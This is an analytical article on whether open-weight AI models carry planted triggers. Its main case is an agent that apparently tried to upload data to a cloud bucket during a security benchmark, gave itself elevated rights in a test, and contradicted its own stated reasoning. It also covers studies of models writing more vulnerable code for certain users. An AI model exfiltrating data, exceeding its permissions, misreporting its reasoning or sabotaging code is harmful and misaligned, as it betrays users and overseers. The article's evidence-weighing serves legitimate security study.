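The payload should also be useful to someone. An upload helps a spy only if it sends valuable data to a place the spy can access. An attacker can exploit a planted security flaw only if they can find it later, so they would probably prefer one familiar kind of flaw to a general increase in mistakes.

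Training records are the most direct evidence that a developer planted a trigger. They might include examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behavior, or reward code that gives the model a higher score for producing it. Without these records, even a sharp, repeatable and useful behavior could come from an outsider who poisoned the data.

### The upload attempt

The Canadian company was Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses and governments. It described the incident on October 26, 2026, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. By late October, people had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

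Cohere was running the model as an agent on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of tasks that a security analyst might do. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. Instead of writing the rule, the model did the following:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools were on the machine.
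3. It read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It issued a command to upload a short test string to a bucket, a kind of online storage folder, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.

The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cornelißen adds, citing The Register, that the reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

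The command would have revealed little if it had succeeded. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that it contained only the fixed test string, not the list of files or the network settings. Either a spy or an ordinary programmer might send a test string first to check that a connection works.

### The rate and the re-run

Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere estimated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week might see up to 100 such calls (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

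That estimate is very uncertain. Cohere published one trace (a record of what the model wrote and did) of an unprompted attempt. If there was one attempt in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 4 million to one in 18,000. At those rates, the same service would see about three to 560 attempts a week.

The low rate doesn't rule out a planted trigger, because a trigger that depends on a rare condition would seldom fire in ordinary tests. The normal re-run is better evidence against one. If the prompt had contained a trigger that works 95% of the time, the re-run would have had only a 5% chance of looking normal.

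A normal re-run is much weaker evidence against an unreliable trigger than against a reliable one. If a trigger worked on only about 8% of attempts, as one of Hu and colleagues' may have done, most re-runs would be normal, and it would take about 36 normal re-runs to rule the trigger out with 95% confidence. The trigger could also have been in something that the model wrote or read only during the first run.

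### Replaying the command

To look for a cause, Cohere used a technique called prefilling, in which it gave the model the beginning of its own recorded work and a partly written command, then let it continue. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to reach an address that servers on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds use to get temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials but acknowledged that the behavior didn't prove intent.

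The researchers then added a command option that saves a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's list of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

These increases are less alarming than they look. A command to save a download needs an address to download from, so the added option makes an address more likely. If both sets of figures are shares of all continuations, suspicious hosts rose 46-fold overall but only about doubled as a share of the continuations with an address, from about one in eight to one in four. Cornelißen also notes that the published script only produces the text of a command and doesn't run anything.

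Critics objected that the prefilled text had steered the model toward the behavior. This is a good reason not to treat 23% or 92% as the rate at which Qwen would do such things by itself. But prefilling doesn't explain the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without it.

The security company Check Point ran its own replays and published them on October 29 in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It cut off the recorded command just after the test string, before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. The completions included 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on a local network, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026).

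The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host could have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the time. A payload trained to send data to one collection point with 95% reliability would have used that host about 61 times. This is the strongest published evidence against a fixed destination, though a planted behavior could in theory use many destinations.

Check Point also tried an earlier starting point, where the model was checking which tools were available. Swapping the order of two tool names, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. A saboteur would have no obvious reason to make a payload depend on the order of those names. The behavior looks more like a model continuing a familiar pattern, which small changes in wording can disturb.

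But all these replays begin after the model has started using a tool, a limit that Check Point acknowledges. They help explain where an upload might go, but not how often the model attempts one. Measuring that rate would require running the original task from the beginning many times. If the rate is one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another attempt.

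### Why the model might have done it

Most outside researchers who commented thought the upload was a leftover from training. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that developers train agents in thousands of simulated working environments and reward them for completing tasks there. If many of Alibaba's environments save files to Alibaba's own cloud, a model could learn to do that as a habit. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or came from something like uncleaned training data.

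This explanation accounts for the Alibaba address without assuming a plan to steal data. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer quoted by Franzen, asked whether a Cohere model that wrote code pointing to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion. Other critics compared the incident to an American model trying to save a file to Amazon's cloud storage.

Some security specialists suggested instead that the model was testing its detection rule. A person writing one might imitate the suspicious activity to see what appears in the logs. That could explain why the model checked the transfer tools and used a harmless string. But Franzen notes that the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running the script, whereas the model attempted an upload. The model also hadn't written a rule to test.

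The training explanation seems more likely, partly because the model was behaving oddly in other ways. Its reasoning described a conversation that hadn't occurred and included a promise not to use tools that the model then used. In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights, then used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside an isolated part of the system. An agent might learn this kind of risky workaround if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any available means. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that the company had seen its own models get "really creative" when trying to break out of their test environments.

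The destination doesn't show whether the behavior was planted. When Franzen queried the bucket after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba Cloud replied that it did not exist. Somebody could have deleted it by then, or the model could have made up the name. Nobody has established who controlled it at the time of the test, if anyone did. An invented address could still be dangerous, because a stranger might register the unused name and collect whatever other copies of the model send there.

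Alibaba could probably resolve much of this by searching its training data for the bucket name. Finding the name in thousands of routine practice tasks would give the behavior an ordinary explanation, but finding it only in examples with an unusual condition would be much more suspicious. As of October 27, Alibaba had not answered requests for comment from VentureBeat or The Register.

### Cohere's interest in the result

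Cohere competes with Qwen and markets its own models as a "sovereign" choice for governments, so it benefits if officials distrust free Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of AISLE, the company behind Mada's demonstration. In its post, Cohere also promoted its own models and called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers.

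The record could still be accurate despite this conflict of interest. When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the trace, the exact tokens and a script for repeating its prefilled tests. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial skeptic who went through the traces considered the evidence strong that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

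The bigger weakness is that Cohere did not publish the same tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek or its own models. If those models also attempt stray uploads about once in 100,000 calls, this is a general problem with agents. If only Qwen does, the cause is more likely to be Alibaba's training, though the behavior could still be accidental.

An adopter can take precautions without knowing the cause. Wes recommends withholding broad authority from the model until someone has investigated further, and Cornelißen advises blocking agents from contacting any address they don't need. Both measures would help against uploads, whether accidental or planned, but wouldn't stop a payload that makes the model write flawed code.

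### Code that gets worse for certain users

The Booz Allen study found behavior closer to what a planted trigger might cause. In more than 2,800 trials, three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. The description of the user would be the trigger, and the vulnerable code would be the payload.

The study had too few trials to reliably detect small effects. Even if every trial involved one of the four Chinese models and the researchers compared just two kinds of user, each combination of model and user type would average only about 350 trials. That is enough to reliably detect a rise in flawed answers from 20% to about 29%, but not a rise of two or three percentage points. The prompts were also unrealistic, in Olejnik's view.

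A more basic problem is that we can't tell from a higher rate of flaws alone what caused it. A saboteur might choose a modest increase, but Heim suggested that political fine-tuning could also cause one.

A better test would vary the user's role in small steps. Researchers could compare a US federal agency with an American hospital, a state government, the French government and an American company that does no government work. They could also leave out the role and put a federal license header in the code. If the extra flaws appeared only for federal users, however those users were identified, a planted trigger would become more plausible. If the flaws increased for foreigners in general, or for any mention of politics, a side effect would be the better explanation.

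It would also help to know what kinds of flaws the models added. A saboteur could easily search an agency's software for one particular flaw, but a mixture of ordinary mistakes would be much less convenient. It would also be valuable for researchers with no product to sell to repeat the work, since Booz Allen is a vendor and so is Hirundo, which tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in October 2026.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of ordinary tasks. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of political training than a deliberate attempt to write insecure code.

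| Observation | Sharp condition | Repeatable | Useful payload | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's upload attempt | None found | Not in the re-run | Doubtful, since it carried only a test string | None public |
| Booz Allen's government users | Not shown | As a higher average rate of flaws | Only if an attacker can find the flaws | None public |
| CrowdStrike's political topics | No, several topics had an effect | As a higher average rate of flaws | Only if an attacker can find the flaws | None public |

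The code studies show a difference over many trials and the Qwen incident does not, so the studies are better evidence that a model treats some prompts differently. But they don't make sabotage a much more likely explanation unless the difference is sharper, or more useful to an attacker, than an accidental one would probably be.

### Suspicion in both directions

China has also raised concerns about American AI products. In July 2026 it warned about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The warning concerned the program that users install on their computers, not the model's weights.

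The warning concerns client software, so it is not evidence of a planted trigger in an American model. Investigators can examine the client program and record what it sends over the network, though the company can change the program's behavior with an update. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so investigators can't download them to look for a trigger.

A Chinese ministry considering an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would be in much the same position as an American agency considering Qwen. The ministry could run the model on an isolated network and check whether it wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned a Chinese government user. If it did, the ministry would still have to find out whether OpenAI had intended this.
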